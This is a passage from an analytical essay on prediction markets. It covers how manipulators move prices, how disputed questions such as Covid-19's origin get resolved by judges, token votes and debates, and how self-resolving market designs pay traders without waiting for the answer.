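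In 16 of the 20 trading periods in one session, the market also included a manipulator who knew the answer. He had four times as much cash as an ordinary trader, which was a third of all the money in the market. His pay depended only on how much the forecasters staked on the wrong answer, not on his own trading profits or losses.

In two sessions without manipulators, the average price in each period correlated at 0.69 and 0.59 with the value implied by all the clues together. In the session with manipulators, the correlation was 0.02, so the price had lost practically all its information. One of the two comparison sessions had the same amount of cash as the manipulated market, which suggests that extra money alone wasn't the cause. But Deck and colleagues ran only one session of each kind, with different traders, so some of the difference may have come from the traders themselves.

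The experiment was designed to give the manipulator every advantage. Hanson and Oprea's result requires opponents with enough money to bet against the manipulator, and the eight people in the experiment had too little. Similar conditions could easily arise in a real market on a disputed question if it had few traders and one side had a rich supporter who cared only about the published number.

### A field experiment on 817 markets

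Before 2025, most evidence from real markets suggested that prices recovered quickly from attempts to move them. In a 1998 study by the economist Colin Camerer, for example, the effect of large bets at racetracks vanished within about 20 minutes. But horse races settle quickly, and Camerer cancelled the bets before the races started.

Rasooly and Rozzi (2025) followed prices for much longer in *How manipulable are prediction markets?* They used Manifold, a site where users create most of the markets and trade in a currency called mana. At the time, users couldn't cash out mana, but they could donate it to charity at 100 mana to the dollar.

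Between December 2023 and April 2024, the researchers randomly assigned 817 markets to three groups. In one group they bought YES until the price had risen by 5 percentage points, in another they bought NO until it had fallen by 5 points, and in the third they did nothing. They then recorded prices every hour for 30 days and once more after 60 days.

The bets opened a gap of 10 points between the raised and lowered markets. The gap shrank to about 7.5 points after a week and 6.9 after 30 days. After 60 days it was still 5.9 points in the 771 markets that hadn't settled. Other traders had corrected part of the error, mostly in the first week.

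Busier markets recovered better. In markets with more traders than the median, a third of the gap had closed after a week, compared with 17% in the others. In markets with more trading in the day before the bet, about half had closed, compared with 19%. Recovery also looked faster for questions that appeared on Metaculus, a separate forecasting site, where 47% of the gap closed in a week, compared with 23% elsewhere. That difference was only weakly significant, but it is plausible because traders who can look up another estimate have less reason to treat a price rise as new information.

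Rasooly and Rozzi included only markets whose price could be moved by 5 points for 200 mana ($2) or less. In many cases the price may have stayed at its new level simply because nobody was paying attention.

The researchers ran the experiment again when Manifold introduced markets in a currency that users could exchange for dollars. They moved prices in 110 markets by 4 points each, spending an average of $15.72. Prices again partly recovered over the next six days, but those that had been raised stayed above those that had been lowered throughout. The experiment was small and stopped early because Manifold closed the dollar markets, but it suggests that the first result wasn't just due to play money.

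Neither experiment shows what would happen in a market with millions of dollars in it. The researchers suspect that a price change of a given size might last longer there, because it would cost more to reverse and would look more like the work of someone with information. But they also found that busier markets recover better, which suggests the opposite.

Almost all the markets were due to settle within about two years. Rasooly and Rozzi left those with later dates out of the main experiment because they are less typical of the markets on other sites, though they acknowledged that very distant ones might be easier to manipulate. Disputed questions may also be more vulnerable, because in their model a manipulated price recovers less when traders disagree. When traders start out agreeing, they all bet against a price that moves away from their shared view. When their opinions are spread evenly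 from 0% to 100%, the price in a simulated market with 11 traders recovers only about 40% of the change, even after everyone has had plenty of time to respond.

### Waiting for the other side to give up

The case for welcoming manipulators assumes that betting against them pays well enough to attract opponents. On a distant question it may not.

Suppose the true chance of an event is 50%, every other trader knows this, and a campaigner has just spent $51.08 to raise the price to 70%. A NO contract now costs 30 cents and has an expected value of 50 cents. An opponent can bring the price back to 50% by spending $33.65 on NO contracts, for an expected gain of $8.72. If the question settles in a week, his expected return is 26% over that week, and other traders will probably compete to make the same trade.

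If the question settles in ten years, the same trade returns 2.3% a year. An opponent who could earn 5% elsewhere would buy only the first few NO contracts, which are the cheapest, and stop when the price of YES had fallen to 69.3%. If the question settles in twenty years, he wouldn't buy any, and the campaigner could leave the price where it is without spending more.

The peanut butter story breaks down on slow questions. The company's spending has no obvious limit only if people keep betting against it, and on a slow question they stop as soon as the return falls below what they can earn elsewhere. An employee who knows that the company is bluffing also has to wait for her money, unless news of the bluff persuades more patient people to buy.

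The wait costs the campaigner money too. On average he will lose $8.72 on his contracts, and he gives up the $32 that his $51 could have earned over ten years at 5% a year. With b at 10,000, the total is about $4,100, which is very cheap for ten years of a favourable price on a question that matters to an industry.

The campaigner may even make a profit if the other traders give up first, as Hanson feared. Suppose a trader thinks the chance is 60% and buys YES at 50 cents. The campaigner then buys NO until the price of YES falls to 35 cents. Two years later the trader needs her money and sells at a loss of 15 cents a contract. Her sale pushes the price of YES down further and makes the campaigner's NO contracts more valuable. If enough traders give up like this, he can sell his contracts at a profit before the question settles. Traders who foresee this have another reason to stay out of the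 market.

Paying people to wait would strengthen the defence. If both stakes were held in a fund that grew as fast as the opponent's other investments, the opponent would have good reason to push the price all the way back to 50%. The fund would also cover the campaigner's cost of waiting, but he would still have to keep buying overpriced contracts from everyone who came to correct the price. By contrast, in a market that pays out on its own later prices, a manipulator could be paid for the error he had caused.

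### Distortion and honest disagreement

Traders can't tell from the price why somebody moved it. A reader of Hanson's blog post asked how an insider with real information could prove that he wasn't a manipulator. If other traders resist every unexplained purchase, they will resist his too. Hanson again replied that the argument holds on average, not for each trade.

A manipulator trades to move the price, and would buy even if he expected to lose money. A rich person who bets on an unpopular theory because he sincerely believes it isn't a manipulator, since he expects to profit. His opinion affects the price more because he has put more money behind it, which is how prices are supposed to work, even if he is wrong.

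This difference in motive should affect how people trade. Someone who wants a profit tries to buy without moving the price, as the company in Hanson's neutrino story did before it published its result. She also stops when the price reaches her estimate. A manipulator wants the price to move, so he may buy quickly, when people are watching, and buy again whenever the price falls back. The traders who bid up the contract on Christ's return to win a second bet had this motive. But an impatient believer might also buy in a hurry, so this pattern suggests manipulation but doesn't prove it.

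Polymarket's blockchain records which accounts were on each side of a trade and which of them started it, so an observer can check whether a price depends on one or two large buyers. The exchange's public feed of orders is a poor substitute. When Dubach used it to infer whether the buyer or the seller had started each trade, the answer matched the blockchain only about 59% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The blockchain doesn't identify the people behind the accounts, though, and one person can have several.

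Unfilled orders may also be informative. In Deck and colleagues' experiment, the manipulators mainly affected the prices of completed trades, while the unfilled bids and asks still carried information about the answer. A manipulator who knew that observers were watching these orders could post misleading ones, but would risk someone accepting them.

Page and Clemen suggested manipulation as a possible cause of the larger bias in political markets, but they had no direct evidence of it. On a slow question, it is often more useful to ask how much a trader would have earned by correcting the price. If the price stays at 70% when betting against it would return 26% in a week, few informed people probably think the chance is 50%. If betting against it would return 2.3% a year for ten years, the price could stay at 70% even if every other trader thought the chance was 50%.

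## Deciding the answer to a disputed question

A campaigner can also try to influence the people who decide the answer, since the price is a forecast of their verdict.

Suppose traders think a claim is 70% likely to be true. They expect the judges to uphold it 80% of the time if it is true and 10% of the time if it is false. A YES contract then has a 56% chance of paying out because the claim is true and the judges recognise it (0.7 × 0.8), and a 3% chance of paying out because the claim is false and the judges get it wrong (0.3 × 0.1). The fair price is 59 cents. In general, if q is the chance that the claim is true, and the judges uphold true claims at rate a and false ones at rate f,

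price = qa + (1 − q)f.

Anyone who knows a and f can work out from a price of 59 cents that traders believe the chance is 70%, but other readers will take the price to mean 59%. With these judges, the price should stay between 10 and 80 cents even if traders become certain of the answer. News also moves the price less than it should. A discovery that raises the traders' belief from 70% to 90% raises the price by only 14 cents.

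When a question is politically charged, people also disagree about the judges. Suppose someone agrees with the first group that the claim is 70% likely to be true, but expects the same panel to uphold a true claim 95% of the time and a false one 40% of the time. He would pay up to 78.5 cents, so he would happily buy from the first group at 70 cents. A bystander might mistake their disagreement about the judges for one about the facts.

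In June 2026, Polymarket had to settle a disputed question about whether Strategy, a company that holds bitcoin, would sell any before the end of May. Strategy did sell some before the deadline but did not disclose the sale until 1 June. During the dispute, YES cost 12 cents, The Defiant reported. Holders of the cryptocurrency token UMA, who vote on Polymarket's disputed questions, then decided that the answer was no, according to The Block's *Trump comments fuel dispute over Polymarket's $120 million 'permanent' Iran peace deal* (2026). A trader who was certain that the sale had happened in time could still have been right to refuse YES at about that price, because the payout depended on the vote.

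### Official statements and news reports

The simplest way to settle a question is to name a source in advance. This works well for temperatures and election results, but much less well for the origin of Covid-19.

The Metaculus question *Before January 1, 2025, will at least two public health agencies claim* asked whether at least two such agencies would state by that date that the virus more likely than not came from a laboratory. The median forecast was 2%. Forecasters were predicting what cautious public bodies would announce by a deadline, so someone nearly sure of a laboratory leak could have agreed with that figure.

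Naming a less cautious source creates a different problem, because the contract's price can then depend on who wins an election. In April 2025 the American government replaced its Covid information sites with a White House page that called a laboratory leak the "true origins" of the virus. *Trump Administration Incorrectly Claims Certainty About Origin of Coronavirus*, an article by FactCheck.org, objected that nobody had established this. A contract that named the White House as its source would still have resolved to YES. Suppose a president from one party would make such a statement with 90% probability and a president from the other with 5%, and each party has an even chance of winning the next election. A contract that pays $1 if the statement is made is then worth 47.5 cents, wherever the virus came from.

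Polymarket often relies on the press to decide answers. In 2026 it listed a contract on whether a laboratory leak of hantavirus, a virus that people usually catch from rodents, would be confirmed by 30 June. Confirmation meant "a consensus of credible reporting", and statements that a leak was possible didn't count, according to Orrery's *Hantavirus lab leak confirmed by June 30?* (2026). On 8 May YES cost 3 cents. That price would have seemed about right to a trader who thought a leak was 30% likely and that reporters had a 10% chance of confirming a real one in time.

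### Judges who bet on being upheld

Hanson preferred paying people to study the question. Traders would choose between contracts with different judges, and he expected them to favour organisations with a long record of fairness. He also liked the idea of a jury drawn at random from people who had never had a stake in the matter. If the same claim kept trading at different prices under two panels, everybody could see that traders thought one panel was biased.

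If judges can divide the dollar between YES and NO, as Hanson wanted, they don't have to declare a certainty they don't feel. The price then becomes a forecast of the judges' estimate. On a bitter controversy, though, timid judges may choose a split near 50% to avoid offending anybody, and traders who expect this will keep the price near 50 cents.

To give judges a reason to be honest, Hanson proposed a second, "appeals" market on the same question, with different judges who would rule much later or receive a much larger fee. After the first verdict, up to a fixed fraction of the first panel's fee would be spent on contracts in the appeals market backing that verdict. The first judges would own these contracts and could sell them immediately, but at a loss.

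Suppose the sum is $1,000 and the contracts cost 50 cents on average. The judges receive 2,000 contracts, which pay $2,000 in total if the second panel agrees with them and nothing if it doesn't. If the judges expect a 90% chance of being upheld, the contracts are worth $1,800 to them. If they have taken a bribe and expect only a 20% chance, the contracts are worth $400. Dishonesty therefore costs them $1,400. That is a useful deterrent in a small market, but it is trivial when the losing side has millions at stake, so the sum would have to grow with the market.

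The first judges are also forecasting what the second panel will think. If the same political pressure is likely to affect both panels, a judge who wants to keep her money will give in to it. A long delay before the appeal is better protection, because the people who cared most about the answer may have retired or died by then.

### The audit lottery

Careful judges are expensive, and a market on an obscure question may not hold enough money to pay them. Hanson proposed solving this by judging only a few such questions, chosen at random.

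In the bet between John and Mary on whether it would rain on Monday, the bank holds $10. A meteorologist will judge the question for $5, but the rules allow the bank to take no more than 10% of the stakes, which is $1. So the bank gambles the $10 on a one in five chance of winning $50. If it loses, both slips become worthless and nobody needs a judge. If it wins, 10% of the stakes is now $5, the meteorologist gets his fee, and whoever was right collects the remaining $45.

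A one in five chance of $45 is worth $9 on average, so the winner does no worse than if judging had cost only $1. The draw doesn't distort the price either, because it is unrelated to the weather. It cuts the chance of payment by the same factor for both slips, and raises the payment by the same factor for both. Traders who dislike the extra risk could insure against it by betting on the other side of the same draw.

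The method becomes less attractive as the fee grows relative to the stakes. Suppose a proper inquiry into the origin of Covid-19 would cost $500,000 and the market held $50,000. With the same 10% limit, the stakes would have to reach $5 million, so the draw would have a 1% chance of succeeding. Someone with $1,000 of winning contracts would have a 1% chance of $90,000 and a 99% chance of nothing. Hanson recognised that most people don't value a tiny chance of a fortune at its average worth, and that they might not bother to bet if their stakes were small enough to avoid this problem.

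The public would also get no verdict 99 times in a hundred. This matters less than it seems, because traders have to prepare for the possibility that the question is drawn for judgment. But a politician who disliked the price could truthfully say that no judge had looked at the question.

### The Rootclaim debate

Two people paid for a verdict on the origin of Covid-19. Rootclaim, a group founded by the Israeli entrepreneur Saar Wilf, publishes probabilities for disputed events. It gave an 89% chance that the virus came from gain-of-function research and escaped by accident. In this kind of research, scientists alter a virus to see what makes it more infectious or harmful. The figure appears in *High Stakes Bet on CoViD's Origins*, a blog post written before the debate.

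Wilf had a standing offer to bet $100,000 on Rootclaim's conclusions. If the truth was likely to come out, the two sides could wait for it. Otherwise they would debate on video before judges both accepted. Astral Codex Ten's *Practically-A-Book Review* recounts that Peter Miller took up the offer after reading about it in the comments on a blog. Rootclaim's terms required each side to place its stake in escrow before the debate began.

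Agreeing on judges can be harder than agreeing on a bet. Wilf had also accepted a challenge from Steve Kirsch, a wealthy opponent of vaccines, and the two had spent a year without agreeing on who should judge it. Wilf and Miller did agree on two judges, a microbiologist and an applied mathematician. Each could rule for a laboratory origin, a natural origin, or neither.

The debate had three rounds. The sides exchanged slides ten days before each one. The judges sent written questions in advance and asked more during the sessions. Yuri Deigin, a well-known supporter of the laboratory theory, argued the genetic evidence for Rootclaim. Both judges decided that the virus had a natural origin, and Miller won the money.

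In *Rootclaim's COVID-19 Origins debate results*, Wilf (2024) blamed the way the judges had handled numbers. He argued that Rootclaim had been generous to the other side and so never called any evidence extremely unlikely under a natural origin, while Miller had offered extreme figures. In his view, when the judges couldn't tell who was right, they chose figures between the two, which favoured whoever had exaggerated more.

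Invented numbers can illustrate the complaint. Suppose Wilf says one piece of evidence favours a laboratory origin by 10 to 1, and Miller says it favours neither side. Miller says a second piece favours a natural origin by 10,000 to 1, and Wilf says it favours neither. A judge who splits each difference by taking the geometric mean gets about 3 to 1 for a laboratory origin on the first piece and 100 to 1 for a natural origin on the second. Together they favour a natural origin by about 32 to 1, even if the two pieces were equally strong.

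This is a weakness of asking judges to weigh probabilities supplied by the parties. It is less convincing as an account of what happened, since either judge could have declared themselves undecided if they felt unable to choose, and neither did. Miller said he had never meant his most extreme odds seriously. Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Comments On The Lab Leak Debate* accepted this and apologised for presenting the odds in a way that made readers hold them against him.

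Wilf didn't change his mind, and he published a further defence of the laboratory theory. But the debate decided who got the $200,000, which is enough to settle a bet. It also gave outsiders, some of whom were trading on the same question, a long and careful comparison of the evidence.

### What the Covid-19 prices measured

Before the debate, the main market on Manifold put the chance of a laboratory origin at 72%. The price fell by 13 points around the release of the debate and by another 12 when Astral Codex Ten published its review. It stood at 52% in April 2025 and at 25% a year later.

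The rules of Manifold's *Did COVID-19 come from a laboratory?* leave the verdict to the market's creator, Isaac King. He will decide once he is more than 98% confident of the answer and doesn't expect relevant new evidence any time soon. He promises to consult other users first and not to bet. A virus collected in the wild counts as coming from a laboratory if it escaped from one unaltered, but a researcher who caught it while collecting samples doesn't count. If King never becomes confident enough, the market will stay open indefinitely. (Manifold lends users their stakes back after a few months, so waiting costs them little.)

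The debate mostly went over evidence that was already public. The price may have fallen because traders understood that evidence better afterwards, or because they expected King or other traders to find Miller's case persuasive. These are all good reasons to sell, and the price alone doesn't show which of them applied.

| Question | What decides it | Price or forecast | What the number mainly measures |
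|---|---|---|---|
| Manifold, laboratory origin | One user becomes over 98% sure | 72%, later 25% | His eventual verdict, or what later traders will think |
| Metaculus, agency statements | Two public health agencies say so by the end of 2024 | 2% | What agencies will announce |
| RAND, laboratory in Wuhan | Nothing | 35% in October 2021 | Forecasters' own opinions |

The last row comes from RAND Forecasting Initiative's *[Experimental] Did COVID-19 originate in a lab in Wuhan, China?* (2021). Its organisers said at the start that they would never settle the question, and they rewarded people only on a companion question about what the crowd would come to think.

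Even on a single site, the wording or the judge may matter. In April 2025, when King's market was at 52%, another Manifold market called "Covid a lab leak?" was at 60%. By Hanson's reasoning, the gap could mean that traders expected the two creators to judge differently. With play money and few traders, it could also mean that nobody had bothered to close the gap. Traders in another market put the chance that King's decision would be controversial at 24%, which seems low for this subject.

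In King's market, as in any bet that counts only if somebody reaches a verdict, the price is also biased toward whichever answer would be easier to prove. Suppose there is a 40% chance that the virus came from a laboratory. If it did, there is a 30% chance that decisive proof will turn up, perhaps in a leaked document. If it didn't, the chance of proof is only 10%, because the infected animals are long gone. The chance of a laboratory origin with proof is then 12%, and the chance of a natural origin with proof is 6%. Traders who care only about the cases in which the bet counts should therefore price YES at 67 cents, even though the chance of a laboratory origin is only 40%.

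If traders could also bet on Hanson's extra verdict of "too vague to judge", its price would at least show how likely they thought it was that the question would go unanswered. If YES cost 20 cents, NO 30 and "too vague" 50, traders would be giving YES a 40% chance if the judges chose either YES or NO. That estimate would still be biased towards whichever answer is easier to prove. The extra verdict also lets judges avoid a political row, and it gives anyone who has bet on it a reason to keep the question vague.

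### Leaving it to later experts

Instead of appointing a panel, a market could pay according to a poll of scientists taken years later. The result can depend heavily on when the poll is taken. *Evidence and Echoes* (Kerrissey and Tofel, 2025) describes how reasonable disagreement among scientists in early 2020 quickly gave way to a dominant view that the virus was natural, and how people who suspected a laboratory origin met heavy criticism. Later, it became widely accepted that a laboratory origin was quite possible. A contract that paid on a poll in mid-2020 would have rewarded traders for predicting which opinion was safe to hold. Whoever chooses the scientists can also shape the result, since virologists, intelligence analysts and experts on laboratory safety may answer differently.

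In *Fixing Academia Via Prediction Markets*, a post on Overcoming Bias, Hanson proposed stating a claim in plain abstract language and betting on what academics will agree about it in a century or two, if they agree at all. A foundation could subsidise the market. If no consensus ever formed, that would usually suggest that research on the question had been less worthwhile. He expected some politics over who would qualify to judge, but less than in the present system of research grants.

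He preferred abstract questions partly because a subsidy for bets on a single experiment goes mainly to the team running it, even though the result is easy to judge. A reader objected that betting on a future consensus would encourage researchers to hide their data and publish false results. Another comment pointed out that academics already have plenty of reasons to do that.

Hanson has also suggested betting on how future academics will rate present work. A young researcher whose colleagues dislike her papers could then cite a high market price as evidence that future academics may rate the papers more highly. Nobody in 2126 will want to read every paper from 2026, but an audit lottery could pick a few for close study and cancel the bets on the rest.

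Such ratings would reward influence and good taste as well as truth, because later scholars may admire a brilliant paper that turned out to be wrong. They would also depend on the politics of the next century. For example, the rating of a paper on the origin of Covid-19 might depend on relations between China and the West. Traders who can't foresee those politics would have little reason to move the price far from where it started.

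### Votes by token holders

Some blockchain-based exchanges don't appoint a judge. On Augur, people who own a token called REP stake it on the answer they believe is correct, and those in the minority lose their stake to the majority. Anyone can challenge a provisional answer by raising enough tokens for a different one. After each successful challenge, the new answer has twice as much staked on it as the one it replaced, so the stakes grow quickly.

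If a challenge reaches 2.5% of all tokens, the system splits. *Augur* (2015) explains that the token then has a version for each possible answer, including "invalid", and every holder must choose one. Traders are expected to desert any version that gives false answers, which should lead holders to choose the true one to protect their money.

This is a clever defence against an obvious lie. If the token holders declared that France had won a match it had lost, everybody would know which version to abandon. But each version might keep millions of sincere supporters if the question were the origin of Covid-19. The threat of losing value is also weak when the wording is ambiguous. Suppose a voter owns $10 million of tokens and stands to win $5 million on a bet. He would lose $1 million overall if an outrageous verdict cut the tokens' value by 60%, but gain $4.5 million if a doubtful one cut it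 by 5%.

Polymarket's largest recent dispute was over what counted as a permanent peace deal between the United States and Iran. People traded almost $479 million on contracts that such a deal would be reached by various dates, according to Calcalist's *Was the Iran deal real?*. The rules required a lasting end to hostilities and excluded temporary truces. In mid-June 2026 the two governments announced a memorandum that promised an "immediate and permanent end to military operations" but gave them 60 days to negotiate a final agreement. One contract had a deadline of 15 June, but Trump didn't sign the memorandum until 17 June, and he told reporters that day that the bombing would resume if he didn't like it.

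Supporters of YES replied that both governments had publicly confirmed a deal, which the rules allowed in place of a signature. The dispute went to holders of UMA tokens, who vote in proportion to the tokens they have staked. More than 99% of the voting power backed YES. A losing trader calculated that seven holders had supplied 50.3% of it.

The seven can't have outvoted everyone else, because almost everyone else voted the same way. YES may have had the better argument, or smaller holders may have voted as they expected the large ones to. The voters' own bets are more troubling. NEWSru.co.il's *Меморандум о прекращении огня между США и Ираном вызвал конфликт на платформе* (2026) reported that at least three of the accounts that voted YES had also bet on YES. *Polymarket’s Arbitration Model Faces Conflict-of-Interest Questions* (Chepkova, 2026) describes an earlier Wall Street Journal analysis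 that found token holders ruling on other markets in which they held positions.

One of the losers, whom Calcalist calls B., had bet that no permanent peace was possible until the two countries settled the nuclear issue. When the memorandum appeared and the price moved against him, he could have sold at an 80% loss, but he was so sure of his view that he held on and lost 100,000 shekels. He may have been right about the peace, since the two countries were attacking each other again within weeks. But his contract depended on whether a particular document met a particular definition by 15 June, and on how the token holders would judge that.

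## Markets that pay traders without waiting for the answer

Traders need a verdict only because their contracts pay according to the answer. An operator can instead pay them according to something known much sooner, such as the outcome of a nearer event or the price in a later market, so that nobody has to wait until 2050 or trust a panel of judges. But traders will study whatever decides their pay, so these designs work only as well as the substitute indicates the true answer.

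### Betting on a nearer event

A market on warming in 2050 could have a companion market on whether the world in 2030 will be at least 1.7 degrees warmer than before industrialisation. Suppose traders put the chance of passing two degrees by 2050 at 70% if it is, and at 30% if it isn't. With c as the chance that 2030 is that warm,

chance for 2050 = 0.7c + 0.3(1 − c).

If c is 50%, the chance for 2050 is also 50%. If new measurements raise c to 80%, it rises to 62%.

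The companion market pays traders in about four years, but the 2030 temperature is only weak evidence about 2050. Once it is known, the chance for 2050 moves from 50% to either 70% or 30%, a squared change of 0.04. The squared changes in an unbiased price that starts at 50% add up to 0.25 on average by settlement, so the 2030 temperature resolves only 16% of the uncertainty about 2050. A researcher who learns something about emissions after 2035 can't profit from it in the companion market.

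Someone also has to estimate the 70% and the 30%. Hanson hoped that conditional bets would supply such estimates. A trader could buy a contract on 2050 that counts only if 2030 reaches 1.7 degrees, and get her money back if it doesn't. But if the bet counts, she still has to wait until 2050. The companion market may be busy and accurate while the estimate linking it to the distant question depends on a handful of trades.

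Forecasters could instead estimate how much the answer to a short-term question would reveal about a distant one. In *Improving judgments of existential risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) propose scoring people on how well they predict one another's judgments, including estimates of this kind. This would help an operator choose better companion questions, though it replaces one unverifiable estimate with another.

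### Chains of short markets

*Iterative Prediction Markets*, a blog post, proposes splitting a long-running market into one market per year. Its example is whether anyone will discover faster-than-light travel before 2030. In a single market with six and a half years to go, a NO contract at 90 cents would earn only about 1.5% a year. In the yearly markets, traders would bet on whether the next year's market will lean towards YES or NO, and only the last market would depend on the real answer.

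A reader replied with the example of a question about whether a die rolled in 2030 will show a six. The last market would be priced at about 17%, which leans towards NO. Traders in the market before it would know this, so their price would fall to zero, and so would every earlier price, even though the chance of a six is one in six.

The operator can avoid this by paying the next market's price, so that a YES contract pays 17 cents if next year's YES price is 17 cents. But this brings back the cost of waiting. If traders want a 5% annual return, someone certain of NO will pay at most 95 cents for a NO contract in the last year. A trader one market earlier expects to receive 95 cents and will pay at most 91. Ten years from the end, the limit is 61 cents, the same as for an ordinary ten-year contract.

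The chain guarantees that traders can cash out, since they receive next year's price even if nobody wants to buy their contracts. But nearly all of them are then betting on what later traders will think. Hirota and Sunder used a similar arrangement in the laboratory sessions where prices lost their connection with the dividend. On a question with no settlement date, such as the origin of Covid-19, the chain would have no last market that pays out according to the true answer.

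Paying traders next year's price is also easy to abuse. Suppose a trader holds 1,000 YES contracts that will pay that price, and next year's market has an automated market maker with b set to 100. Raising the price from 50% to 70% just before the payment costs her $51 and earns her an extra $200. The traders who bought contracts on Christ's return to win a bet on the price did much the same thing.

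### Settling on the market's own last price

A self-resolving market pays traders according to later prices or forecasts in the same market. The law professor Michael Abramowicz discussed such markets in his book *Predictocracy* (2007). *Self-resolving information markets* (Ahlstrom-Vij and Williams, 2018) tested a version in which each contract pays its price at a closing time that traders don't know in advance.

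A market that pays traders without waiting for the answer looks like Keynes's newspaper competition, because traders want to bet on whatever the others will bet on. Ahlstrom-Vij and Williams thought it might work better than that. Traders can't talk to one another, and the question itself is the only thing they are all sure to have noticed. They may therefore answer it as if the truth would decide their pay, which Ahlstrom-Vij and Williams call the "face value" hypothesis. Traders who predict the others' answer early earn the most, so they have a reason to look for evidence. Shares are a partial precedent, because investors still follow company profits even though no final event reveals a share's correct price.

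In 2008, the researchers Graefe and Weinhardt tried an alternative in which experts traded in a separate market and everyone else was paid according to the experts' price. Ahlstrom-Vij and Williams objected that this requires two markets, and that an organiser who already knows who the experts are has less need of a market.

For their own experiment, Ahlstrom-Vij and Williams recruited four students in Canterbury and two professionals in Melbourne. Half of the markets settled on real outcomes and half on their own final prices. Trading looked very similar in both, but the researchers acknowledged that six people were too few to support statistical conclusions. The results of the only earlier experiment they knew of were confidential for reasons of national security.

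*Self-resolving Information Markets*, a follow-up by Ahlstrom-Vij, compared pairs of markets that differed only in how they paid traders. Prices within a pair moved together much more than prices in randomly matched markets, and the two ways of paying produced about equally accurate prices on average. This is reasonable evidence that people will take a question at face value when nothing else stands out, but on politically sensitive questions something else often does, such as the official view.

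### Paying by the last trader's forecast

*Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes* (Srinivasan, Karger and Chen, 2023) describes a market designed to give traders a reason to be honest even though nobody ever learns the answer. Traders arrive one at a time. Each sees all the earlier forecasts, adds what she knows and reports a probability. After every report, there is a small fixed chance that the market ends. The market pays the last few traders a flat fee and each of the others according to how far she moved the forecast towards the final one.

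If the forecast was p before her report, she changed it to q, and the final forecast is f, then

payment = f ln(q/p) + (1 − f) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)).

This is the difference between two cross-entropies, which measure how badly one forecast fits another. Suppose she moves the forecast from 50% to 70%. If the final forecast is 80%, she receives

0.8 ln(0.7/0.5) + 0.2 ln(0.3/0.5) = 0.167.

If later traders bring the forecast back to 50%, the same formula gives −0.087, so she loses money. She breaks even if the final forecast is about 60%.

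Srinivasan and colleagues show that an operator can run this as an ordinary market with an automated market maker. The only change is that each YES contract pays the final forecast instead of a dollar or nothing. With b set to 100, a trader who moves the price from 50% to 70% buys 84.73 contracts for $51.08. If the final forecast is 80%, the contracts pay $67.78, a gain of $16.70, which is the 0.167 above multiplied by 100.

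### Why honesty can pay

A trader earns the most, on average, by reporting the final forecast she expects. If she expects 70%, moving the forecast there from 50% earns her 0.082 on average, compared with 0.061 for stopping at 60% and 0.054 for going on to 80%.

If everybody is honest, she should also expect the final forecast to match her own belief, on average. Later traders will see her report and add their own evidence, but she can't tell in advance whether that evidence will raise or lower the forecast. If she could, she would already have adjusted her belief.

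But a trader can also profit by lying, because later traders believe her lies too. In an example from Srinivasan and colleagues, the forecast starts at 50%. The first trader's evidence could lead her to either 49% or 99%, and it leads her to 49%. The only other trader knows almost nothing and will nearly copy whatever she reports. If she truthfully reports 49%, she barely moves the forecast and earns almost nothing. If she reports 99%, the other trader reports about 99% too, and she earns about 0.64.

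The solution is to have many informed traders trade after the one who lies, so that their combined evidence outweighs her lie. The number needed depends mainly on how good their evidence is. The table uses the formula from Srinivasan and colleagues to give the number of later traders that is enough to guarantee that a lie shifts the final forecast by at most one percentage point on average. It assumes that each trader has one piece of evidence for or against the claim.

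| How often each trader's evidence points the right way | Later traders needed |
|---|---|
| 90% | 11 |
| 70% | 45 |
| 60% | 149 |

The last traders to report receive the flat fee. If the operator needs 45 of them and wants to score the forecasts of another 100 on average, the market should have a 1 in 145 chance of closing after each report. Each trader then has about a 27% chance of getting the flat fee, but nobody knows in advance who will get it. If the closing date were public, the last 45 would know their pay didn't depend on their forecasts.

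Srinivasan and colleagues prove that honesty is an equilibrium if there are enough later traders, meaning that no trader can gain by lying if all the others are honest. The number of later traders needed also depends on how easily a trader could pass off one piece of evidence as a slightly different one. An operator who doesn't know how easy that is can still guarantee that no trader gains more than some small amount by lying, which makes honesty an approximate equilibrium.

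### Assumptions and other equilibria

The proof assumes that traders are rational, care only about their average winnings, and know this about one another. They must start from the same beliefs and differ only in what they have learned since. Different evidence must lead to different conclusions, so that later traders can work out a trader's evidence from her report. Each trader's evidence must be independent of everyone else's, given the true answer. Every trader must know something useful, but none can have evidence that is close to decisive.

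A long-running controversy is likely to violate several of these assumptions. The two sides in the Rootclaim debate had seen much of the same evidence and still disagreed, which suggests that they started from different beliefs or interpreted the evidence differently. Experts also tend to rely on the same few papers. If 45 of them have read the same mistaken study, they don't supply 45 independent pieces of evidence, and the final forecast will contain the same mistake. The proof also ignores the work of gathering evidence, which takes years for questions about the climate.

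Honest reporting is one equilibrium, but so is everyone repeating the same figure, because a trader who expects the others to repeat it does best by repeating it too. Srinivasan and colleagues make this less appealing by paying for changes to the forecast, so traders who repeat it earn nothing, though the first trader can still earn something by moving the forecast to the agreed figure. Everyone would earn more if they were all honest, but one honest trader can't bring that about. Suppose a trader believes the probability is 40% while everyone else repeats an official figure of 2%. If she reports 40% and later traders return the forecast to 2%, she loses 0.42.

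Traders could also all report the opposite of what they believe and earn exactly as much as honest ones, though such an agreement is very unlikely. A more serious problem can arise if the operator tries to pay traders sooner by basing each payment on the forecast made a fixed number of places later. If that number is even, traders can alternate between 0% and 100%, so that each seems to correct the previous forecast completely. The formula then gives every trader an infinite payment. Basing all payments on the same final forecast prevents this and limits the sponsor's loss.

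### Correcting a manipulated forecast

In an ordinary market, a trader who bets against a manipulator eventually profits if she is right and can wait. In *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets* (2024), Peter McCluskey objects that a market that pays out at its own last price offers no such reward. A manipulator can push the price wherever he likes, and if it stays there, the traders who bet against him lose money.

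McCluskey considers the random ending an important improvement. If 10 of 100 traders are manipulators, the chance that one of them makes the final forecast is only 10%. If the manipulators always report 90% and the other traders always return the forecast to 50%, the final forecast will be 54% on average. A trader who finds the forecast at 90% and moves it back to 50% can expect to earn 0.42 without waiting for the true answer. On a slow question, this may protect against manipulation better than an ordinary market does.

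However, the defence depends on an honest majority. If more than about 58% of later traders are manipulators, moving the forecast all the way back to 50% loses money. One person with many accounts could exceed that share, so the operator would have to check identities. The 10% figure is also optimistic, because honest traders may mistake a manipulator's report for evidence and partly adopt it in their own forecasts.

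McCluskey doubts that traders will be honest if they are certain that no outside evidence will ever decide their pay. He finds the assumption more plausible if there is some chance of a real verdict, even a very small one. A simple calculation supports him. Suppose every trader believes 40%, the official figure is 2%, and there is a 10% chance that the market will pay according to the truth. A trader who expects the others to repeat 2% should report

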